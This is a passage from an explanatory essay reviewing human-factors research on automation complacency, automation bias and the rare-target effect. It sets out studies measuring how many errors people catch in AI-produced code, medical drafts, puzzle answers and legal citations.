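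Mackworth's volunteers had no automation to trust, and they were bad at spotting rare events even though watching for them was their whole job. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation turns skilled work into this kind of watching. Hollnagel and Dekker restate her argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, often without adequate support. The more advanced the system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. Companies install automatic control because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, but then ask the operator to make sure it is working.

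Bainbridge also pointed out that an operator can't follow a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree. People who ask a language model about a subject it knows better than they do are in a similar position. (Bainbridge worried too that operators would lose the skills they no longer practised, which is a separate problem.)

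A related difficulty underlies the split between authority and responsibility that David Woods described in 1985 and Karen Feigh applies to AI. The machine produces a complete solution, and a person who has not worked on the problem must accept or reject it, with little basis for rejecting it. If most of the machine's solutions are good, accepting all of them takes the least work and nearly always turns out well.

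*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this affects how well people monitor. Forty people operated a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some operators, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

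After about 20 minutes, the operators whose automated routine had constant reliability had become much worse at catching its failures. They caught about 33%, compared with 82% for the operators whose routine's reliability kept changing. Some of the constant routines missed many malfunctions, so people may stop watching even a mediocre system if its performance never seems to change.

The operators missed the automation's failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

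### Following advice and waiting for it

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested how often people with an automated aid miss a problem because the aid doesn't flag it (errors of omission) or follow its advice when it is wrong (errors of commission). They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Half also had an aid that signalled when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was not perfect but that the gauges were always right.

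On six occasions the aid failed to report an event. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, while students who had only the gauges missed 3%. On six other occasions the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time. A glance at the gauges would have prevented either kind of mistake.

People also adopt wrong answers from current AI models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's suggestion adopted it 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Even those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Many of them probably didn't know enough to judge the suggestion, which is a different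 problem from failing to look at a gauge. More careful checking would have helped them only if they could have looked the answer up.

### How attention moves elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such findings in 2010 and proposed that automation complacency (checking too little) and automation bias (deferring to the machine) both arise from how people divide their attention.

The model starts with the system, the person and the situation. People have little reason to watch a system that has been reliable and consistent. Some people are also more inclined than others to trust automation, and a heavy workload gives everyone something else to attend to. Together, these factors draw attention away from the information a person would need to check the system. The manager with the tutoring summary, for example, might answer emails instead of opening the report.

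Attention can also lapse while a person seems to be checking. Someone may look at a gauge that contradicts the automated advice without taking in what it shows. In the same way, the manager could open the results table, look at the 4 per cent and still approve a summary that has 14. A record of the pages opened would make the check look thorough.

If a person skips a check and the system was right, they have saved effort and lost nothing, so they will be more inclined to skip the check next time. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. If the system was wrong and the person notices, their trust drops and then recovers slowly. If the system was wrong and nobody notices, the person has made an error of omission or commission but may learn the same lesson as if the system had been right. This third case is likely to be common with text, because a manager who never opens the report may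 never learn that the summary was wrong, whereas a pilot who misses a fuel problem will eventually find out.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency and bias affect experts as well as beginners. In one experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups became complacent. In another, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned of possible conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end of a simulation, far fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they had worked without the device. In a third experiment, pilots received a false alert to shut down an engine. All of them did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

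The review also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Letting people experience failures during training may help somewhat. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help, since the bias also affects teams. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as in the 1993 experiment.

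In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose a rival explanation, that people's attentional capacity itself shrinks when their workload falls, so an operator with little to do has less attention available when something goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey instead emphasize competition from other work. Shrinking capacity doesn't easily explain why the operators who only monitored in 1993 performed best, since they had the lightest workload. But Mackworth's volunteers also had only one task, and their performance got worse. How long people have been watching and how often anything happens may matter.

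### Why people miss rare targets

A reliable system's errors are also rare, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in images that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people who looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Radiologists show the effect in their work too. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe report that experts missed more cancers in the clinic, where cancers are rare, than when they looked at the same cases in a set where cancers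 were common.

| Searchers | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers | 7% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, no corrections | 10% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% |
| Expert mammographers | 12% | 30% |

A searcher has to decide how much evidence is enough to report a target. Statistical decision theory gives the best threshold. Suppose *p* is the share of cases that contain a target. Something the searcher sees counts as evidence if it is more likely when a target is present than when none is, and the ratio between those two likelihoods measures its strength. The searcher should report a target if

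strength of evidence > (1 − p) ÷ p × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half of the cases contain a target. When only 1% of cases contain one, the threshold is 99, so the searcher should report a target only if the evidence is at least 99 times as likely with a target present as without one.

This can greatly increase the share of targets missed. For example, a reviewer judging 1,000 sentences one at a time might classify 93% of both the right and the wrong ones correctly when half are wrong. If only ten were wrong, a reviewer using the old threshold would miss about one error but mark about 69 correct sentences as wrong. With the new threshold, the reviewer would mark only about one correct sentence as wrong but miss about five of the ten errors, even though total mistakes would fall from about 70 to six or seven. These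 figures assume that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to raise a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the best threshold goes back to 1. People who want to catch nearly every rare error therefore have to accept many false alarms.

People seem to raise their threshold for reporting a target. Among Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers who could not correct their answers, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as targets became rare, while misses tripled. People also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare. They therefore miss some targets because they never look at them.

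Fleck and Mitroff think the cause is simpler, and that people got used to pressing the "absent" key and often pressed it just before realizing they had seen a target. When people could take back an answer, the difference in miss rates between rare and common targets was no longer statistically significant. But each group had only ten people, with 20 rare targets each, so the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate effect. And when Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more realistic images of luggage, searchers still missed many rare targets even though they could correct their answers.

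More recent evidence points to daydreaming. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among L shapes, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect in most of the analyses. Its exact share is uncertain because the researchers relied on self-reports and could not assign people to daydream.

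Knowing about the effect doesn't seem to remove it. When Wolfe and colleagues warned people who answered too quickly, those people slowed down but still missed many rare targets. In an experiment described in *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, Lau and Huang told some people that targets would be common and others that they would be rare, regardless of the true rate. Errors followed the true rate and not the instructions, but the participants may not have believed what they were told, and other research suggests that expectations also matter. The Scientific American article *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control over this behavior.

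### What rarity means for AI text

If reviewers of text behave like these searchers, each remaining error will be more likely to slip through as language models make fewer of them. The total number of errors that get through may still fall. At Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets are common, and three of ten when they are rare. They would miss 35 rare targets only if they searched about twelve times as many images. A similar increase is possible with text, because people tend to produce more of it when a model rarely errs, and to use it for more important purposes.

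People may also be more likely to miss a particular kind of error when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reader who often corrects awkward phrases in AI drafts may therefore still miss a rarer error, such as an invented citation.

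All these experiments used pictures, and the evidence on text is less direct. *Human Error* reports an experiment on job insecurity in which participants compared customer orders with billing receipts and check sheets. This is close to checking a summary against its source, but the researchers put errors in half of the orders, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when errors are rare. Yamada's students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the better machine translation, as the rare-target effect predicts, but that may be because those errors were harder to spot.

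*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looks for habituation in people who review AI-written code, meaning a weakening response as they see more of it. Reviewers' behavior changed in a way consistent with habituation, but the wording of their comments did not deteriorate as expected. The approval rate followed a steady trend rather than shifting abruptly. Approval rates alone can't show that reviewers are missing more errors, since reviewers should also approve more code if it improves. A direct test would be to plant the same errors in two sets of documents, one otherwise nearly perfect and the other full of mistakes, and compare the catch rates.

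Such a test might not give the result the picture experiments suggest. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) contrasts the rare-target effect with an opposite one, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rare. In the best-known demonstration, people looking for blue dots began to call purple ones blue when blue dots became scarce. A reviewer who finds no serious errors might similarly start to object to harmless wording, which would produce more false alarms but wouldn't necessarily help the reviewer notice a wrong figure.

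### Is complacency a real phenomenon?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove the operator was "complacent", a word that suggests they did something wrong. An operator with several tasks can't watch every gauge constantly. If a gauge shows each failure for 30 seconds and the operator checks that gauge once a minute, they will catch only half of the failures, even with perfect discipline. Checking more often would take time away from flying the aircraft, which might be more dangerous.

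Moray and Inagaki therefore argued that operators count as complacent only if they check less often than the best strategy requires. This is a fair objection to the 1993 experiment, which showed that people with a steady routine caught fewer failures, but didn't show how often they should have looked at the gauges. By the same reasoning, a manager who skips a check isn't complacent if the check would cost more than the errors it prevents, as the cost model described earlier allows.

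Later researchers tried to answer the objection by choosing tasks with a clear standard for checking. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had people use an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could count how many of those readings each person looked at. People tended to skip some. This count measures insufficient checking more directly than a missed failure does, but it doesn't show whether the skipped readings were worth the time.

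Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue more generally, in *Human factors and folk models*, that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion that renames a problem without breaking it down into anything measurable. Investigators who infer complacency from a pilot's missed warning, and then use complacency to explain why the pilot missed it, have explained nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel add that nobody can prove such an explanation false and that people easily extend it to situations it was never meant for. They recommend describing how people perform instead of speculating about their state of mind.

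This is a strong objection to using the word "complacency" in accident reports, but a weaker one to the experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues compared catch rates under two conditions and could have found no difference. They measured a real effect, even if "complacency" is a poor name for it. The word also covers at least two different things, a sensible decision to check less and a lapse.

Someone who sensibly decides to check less knows which parts they haven't checked and would check them if the stakes were higher, whereas someone who lapses believes they have checked, so raising the stakes may do little. Mind wandering is a lapse, and so is looking at the right table without taking in the number. A stricter threshold for reporting errors is harder to classify. It is sensible when misses and false alarms are about equally bad, but it becomes a lapse if people keep it when a miss would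 be disastrous, as the research on cancer screening suggests they do. People can also decide rationally from a wrong estimate. If the manager underestimates how many drafts contain a serious error, better information about the error rate would help, but telling the manager to concentrate wouldn't correct the estimate.

### How reading a draft differs from watching a dial

Some of these findings probably apply to text better than others. A draft stays in view while the reader checks it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about medical screening images, contrasting them with the brief signals in the classic vigilance experiments. The reader can therefore go back and correct a hasty judgement, and being able to do this reduced misses in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment.

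However, readers have to notice that their minds wandered before they can go back. They can also stop whenever they like. A manager can approve a summary after thirty seconds and turn to something else, while an operator on a two-hour watch has to stay until it ends. Office workers nearly always have something else to do, and Parasuraman and colleagues' operators neglected the automation when they had other tasks competing for their attention.

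The manager's evidence is also harder to find. The students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's study could see the correct gauges on the same screen as the wrong advice, and many still followed it. To check the 14 per cent, the manager has to find a table in a 40-page report. If people skip a check that takes one glance, they will probably skip a ten-minute check more often.

Unlike a dial, a draft can also give reasons for its figures. It can state falsely that scores rose by 14 per cent, then explain the rise by saying that pupils worked in small groups with the same tutor every week. The explanation may be true of tutoring in general and still make the false figure more believable. A manager who wonders whether 14 per cent is plausible will find an argument for it in the next sentence, but that argument was written by the same model that got the figure wrong.

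## How many errors do people catch in AI output?

Most people say they check what a language model gives them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, which asked in an open question whether, why and how they checked AI results. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes (13% always) and 24% described checking rarely or never.

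People meant different things by "checking", though. A quarter of the people who answered said they compared the output with other sources, such as a web search. Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that these people may not check output that contains only hard-to-spot errors. The 14% in the tutoring summary is one such error. One respondent didn't check at all "because I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

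These answers are compatible with Lockey and Gillespie's finding that most employees who use AI at work have relied on output they did not evaluate, since the same person can check some outputs and not others. But people can't report the errors they missed, so researchers need to know where the errors are to find out how many of them people catch.

### Hidden defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent, a language model that writes and changes program files by itself. Each person did six tasks, and the researchers chose the agent's first solution to each one in advance. Two solutions were correct, two had an error that made a set of automatic checks fail, and two had a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their code,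 but the instructions said the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

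Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got.

| What the participant did | Hidden defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these steps. Hardly anyone skipped the review. Participants most often missed defects because their reviews were too general. They reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five cases, the participant ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't understand what the result meant.

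Participants' confidence was a very poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one hidden defect but not the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. People seem to have some idea of when they are checking more than usual, but not of whether they have checked enough.

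Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The longer time includes the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the remaining defects. Participants also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they didn't, which suggests that some of the useful work was reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

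Participants who called themselves beginner programmers fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. However, there were only six beginners, who fixed two of 12 defects, and seven advanced programmers, who fixed eight of 14. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share of defects fixed.

The most striking result is based on even less data. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that a single good result is enough to make people less careful again, as we would expect from research on reliable automation. But only six people had the intervening task, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Overall, participants did about as well on hidden defects after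 a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. In between, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. Participants were no more likely than before to go beyond the required checks, but they found the defect in more of their reviews. One explained that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions. Practice may also have helped. A manager who sends out a summary with a wrong figure may never get this kind of feedback.

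The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another task, a difference the researchers had not noticed in their pilot. With six different tasks, the overall rate could easily have been 25% or 55%.

### Doctors and faulty advice

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, which are closer to ordinary prose, before sending them. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors.

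The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. If both ranges apply to each of the four faulty drafts separately, only 25% to 35% of the doctors corrected each error. At least four doctors would also have edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so a hospital can't take an edited draft as proof that somebody checked it. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error, though 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

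Fewer errors may reach real patients, because doctors can ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used AI drafts only 19.4% of the time overall. Doctors in a simulation also know that no patient will suffer, so they may check less carefully. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were faulty, and the doctors might have caught a smaller share of the errors if errors had been rarer.

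Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI. One group saw sound advice from a language model in every case, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

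The trial shows that these physicians could not fully make up for the errors, even though they had learned about the limits of such models. It does not show what share of the errors they caught. It also does not show whether they would have done better alone, because every group received advice. The group with errors was both harmed by bad advice and deprived of good advice on three cases.

### Puzzles and a business problem

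Doctors who miss an error may lack the knowledge to recognize it. That is a less likely explanation when people miss errors in puzzles that anyone can check with simple arithmetic. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is five cents.

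Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people could use an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give right answers to some problems and wrong answers to others, chosen at random. Participants accepted the wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time and right ones 93% of the time. The two articles may be describing different subsets of the experiments.

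Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides one's own intuition and reasoning. People with access to the assistant were more confident, by 11.7% according to The Next Web, and their confidence rose even when the answer they adopted from it was wrong. People surrendered more often if they trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on a test of reasoning ability.

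Some participants who accepted a wrong answer would have got the problem wrong anyway, because the test consists of problems that mislead people. The acceptance rate therefore overstates the damage the assistant did, although its wrong answers did lower accuracy compared with having no assistant. Lack of motivation or feedback also explains part of the result. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for a right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. PsyPost reports that they rejected 42% of the faulty answers, while the other half rejected 20%.

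Professionals make the same kind of mistake. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group. They gave about half of the consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would tend to get it wrong. The consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes, and the figures alone pointed to the wrong conclusion. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who had GPT-4.

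The results of the consultants who worked alone show that the problem was well within their abilities. But each consultant with AI wrote their own requests and got their own replies, so the difference of 14 to 24 percentage points doesn't show how many of them saw a wrong answer, or how many of those rejected it. Current models would probably solve this problem, but the finding is still relevant wherever a model makes an error that its user would have avoided.

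### Better on average, worse where the model is wrong

People can get more answers right with AI help and still catch few of its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

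According to counts from Chanda and colleagues, the AI system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before they saw its answer, but in only 31 afterwards. Since the same people answered the same questions minutes apart, the AI's answer is the likely cause of the drop.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and plans that an AI agent proposed to carry out. Three people answered each item without help, and the researchers took their most common answer as the group's. They also collected answers from people who had one of two kinds of AI help. In one, a model offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with reasons. In the other, a model divided the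 task into parts, completed those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Form of help | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with citations (Chanda and colleagues) | 52% → 34% | 73% → 90% | 70.8% → 82.6% |
| Candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
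| Task in parts (Shi and colleagues) | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed in Shi and colleagues' experiment because gains and losses nearly canceled out. The model that supplied the candidate answers was right on 65.3% of the items. The groups with help gained 7.3 points on those items, which added 4.8 points to the average, and lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which took away 5.6. An organization that tracked only overall accuracy would miss the large loss on the items the model got wrong, which matter most when people are used to catch its errors.

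The first row of the table doesn't measure quite the same thing as the other two. Illingworth's article, cited earlier for the fall from 36.7% to 20.6%, describes this experiment. Those figures are people's accuracy on items the model got wrong when it worked alone, not the share of errors they caught in a draft they could see. The people without help saw no AI answer, and those with help may have seen a different answer from the one the model gave alone. Shi and colleagues also call their comparisons observational, so differences between the groups of raters may account for some of the gap.

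Still, more direct evidence from the same experiment supports the same conclusion. When the model's favorite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people seldom picked the right one. On one set of questions, about how well conversations matched certain values, only 16% of those who chose a listed answer in these cases picked the right one, although they couldn't see which one the model preferred. On another set, the second kind of assistant had already filled in 96% of the parts. People were supposed to supply the judgement the model lacked, but they mostly reviewed its answers.

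The results also varied widely by subject. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. People without help correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed plans that were unsafe, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for people with help.

Citations had a mixed effect on the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the system, but in only eight of 23 if at least one did. So the doctors did use the citations as evidence, and were usually misled when a source appeared to back a wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't decide at random which answers had convincing citations, so the questions with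 a convincing but misleading source may also have been harder.

The physicians also failed to follow correct advice. In 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and the system right, they didn't end up with the right answer. Reviewers who simply became more suspicious would keep more of their own right answers, but would probably also reject more good advice.

### The results side by side

| Study | Reviewers | Task | Errors present | Share caught |
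|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Review and repair an agent's code | 71 hidden defects | 39% fixed |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Edit replies to patients | 4 in 18 drafts | About 25% to 35% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | Answer medical questions | 92 wrong answers in 736 | 34% ended with the right answer |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people | Solve reasoning puzzles | Wrong answers assigned at random | About 20% overruled |
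| Shi and colleagues | 416 raters | Judge answers, plans and conversations | Items the model alone got wrong | No catch rate; 21% to 22% right with help, 36% to 37% without |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Diagnose written cases | Wrong advice on 3 of 6 cases | No catch rate; score of 73%, against 85% with sound advice |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | About half of 758 consultants | Solve a business problem | Varied with each consultant's requests | No catch rate; 60% to 70% right, against 84% without AI |

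People caught fewer than half of the errors in each of the four studies that reported something like a catch rate. Averaging the figures would be a mistake because the tasks differed. A programmer had to find and repair a defect, while a puzzle solver only had to reject an answer. The researchers also chose errors that people might plausibly miss, whereas real output contains obvious ones too. Participants who knew they were in an experiment may have looked harder than they would at work, or cared less about the result.

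None of these experiments tested the manager's job, which is to check a few pages of prose against a long source. The experiment with doctors' replies comes closest, but the doctors relied mainly on medical knowledge and the patient's message. Only the studies that included unaided work show how many errors people would have made by writing the text or code themselves. The programmers who fixed only 39% of the agent's hidden defects might have introduced others if they had written all the code themselves.

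### Courts, journals and clinics

Outside the laboratory, invented citations are the easiest errors to count, because anyone with the right database can confirm that a source doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York lawsuit against an airline, lawyers filed a brief that contained six made-up cases. The court learned that one lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. The colleague who signed the brief had not read any of them. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

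Many similar cases followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, and it contained several hundred by the end of 2025. Each entry involves an error that got past the person responsible for the document, even though a search for the case would have exposed it. Many of these people represented themselves and may not have known how to look up a case. A decision gets into the database only if an opponent or a judge noticed the problem, so the database doesn't measure how many inventions went unnoticed or how many lawyers found and deleted invented cases before filing.

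Invented references also get into scientific papers, which more people read before publication. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text, reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 papers, about 1% of those accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS for 2025. Each paper's authors and several expert reviewers had a chance to notice them. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and a false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. Reviewers mostly spend their time on the methods and results, and they have no reason to look up a reference that seems normal.

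Medical records give a rough catch rate outside the laboratory. Agweyu and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system that advised clinicians in African primary care. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that study, 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final clinical record. The other 48, or 42%, did not. That is close to the share of hidden defects that the programmers fixed, but the similarity may be a coincidence. Clinicians may have left out some harmful recommendations without noticing a problem, for instance because they never read them. The recommendations that reached the record didn't necessarily harm patients.

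### When experts disagree about what is an error

A catch rate requires a list of the errors present, and experts don't always agree on the list. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues had ten people with clinical backgrounds rate the same 50 decisions by AI systems, working only from the evidence available at the time of each decision. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

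kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.28 for whether a decision contained an error. If raters called half of the decisions faulty, any two of them would have agreed about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was lower on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm (0.16) and barely better than chance on whether it was unacceptable (0.04).

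Experts would probably agree more often on a typical mixture of decisions. An automated judge had already flagged all 50 as faulty, so the sample left out most of the decisions that everyone would have accepted. But in a larger exercise, the clinicians' combined ratings confirmed an error in only 84 of 150 flagged decisions. If the flags were the standard, a reviewer who accepted the other 66 would be recorded as missing 66 errors, even though the clinicians' ratings confirmed none of them.

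Experimenters who plant errors can avoid much of this problem by choosing errors with a definite right answer. In the tutoring summary, the wrong figure and the invented citation are like this, but the missing caveat is harder to score. Chen and colleagues note that clinicians differ in which omissions they count and how long they think an action can safely wait, and managers will likewise disagree about which warnings a 300-word summary needs. If a manager approves the summary without the caveat, an observer can't tell from the approved text whether the manager overlooked the warning or read it in the report and decided the school board didn't need it.

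## What makes a review catch more errors?

Making each check quicker is the best-supported way to catch more errors. Researchers have also tried marking doubtful passages, having people answer before they see the AI's answer, and adding second reviewers, with mixed results. In most of their experiments, people chose among fixed answers. Both *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) and Welzel and Vincent note that there is much less research on over-reliance in writing. The findings therefore apply best to the parts of a text that are plainly right or wrong, such as a figure or a citation.

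### Evidence that is quick to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used mazes to vary how hard a task was to do and how hard it was to check. Participants were asked which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

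In small and medium-sized mazes, people accepted wrong exits about as often with a highlighted path as without one. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this difference to effort. Solving a small maze is almost as easy as following the path, so the path saves little effort. In a large maze, following the path is much easier than solving the maze, so people who don't want to rely blindly on the AI have an easier way to check its answer.

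The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as when they saw no path at all, presumably because tracing the words onto the maze was too much work. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

Anyone who followed the path could see the mistake, which is rarely true of errors in prose. The closest equivalent in the tutoring summary would be a link that opens the report's results table at the right row. A manager who saw 4 per cent there and 14 per cent in the summary would find the error in seconds. A paragraph about why tutoring works would take as long to read and wouldn't give the manager a figure to check against the summary.

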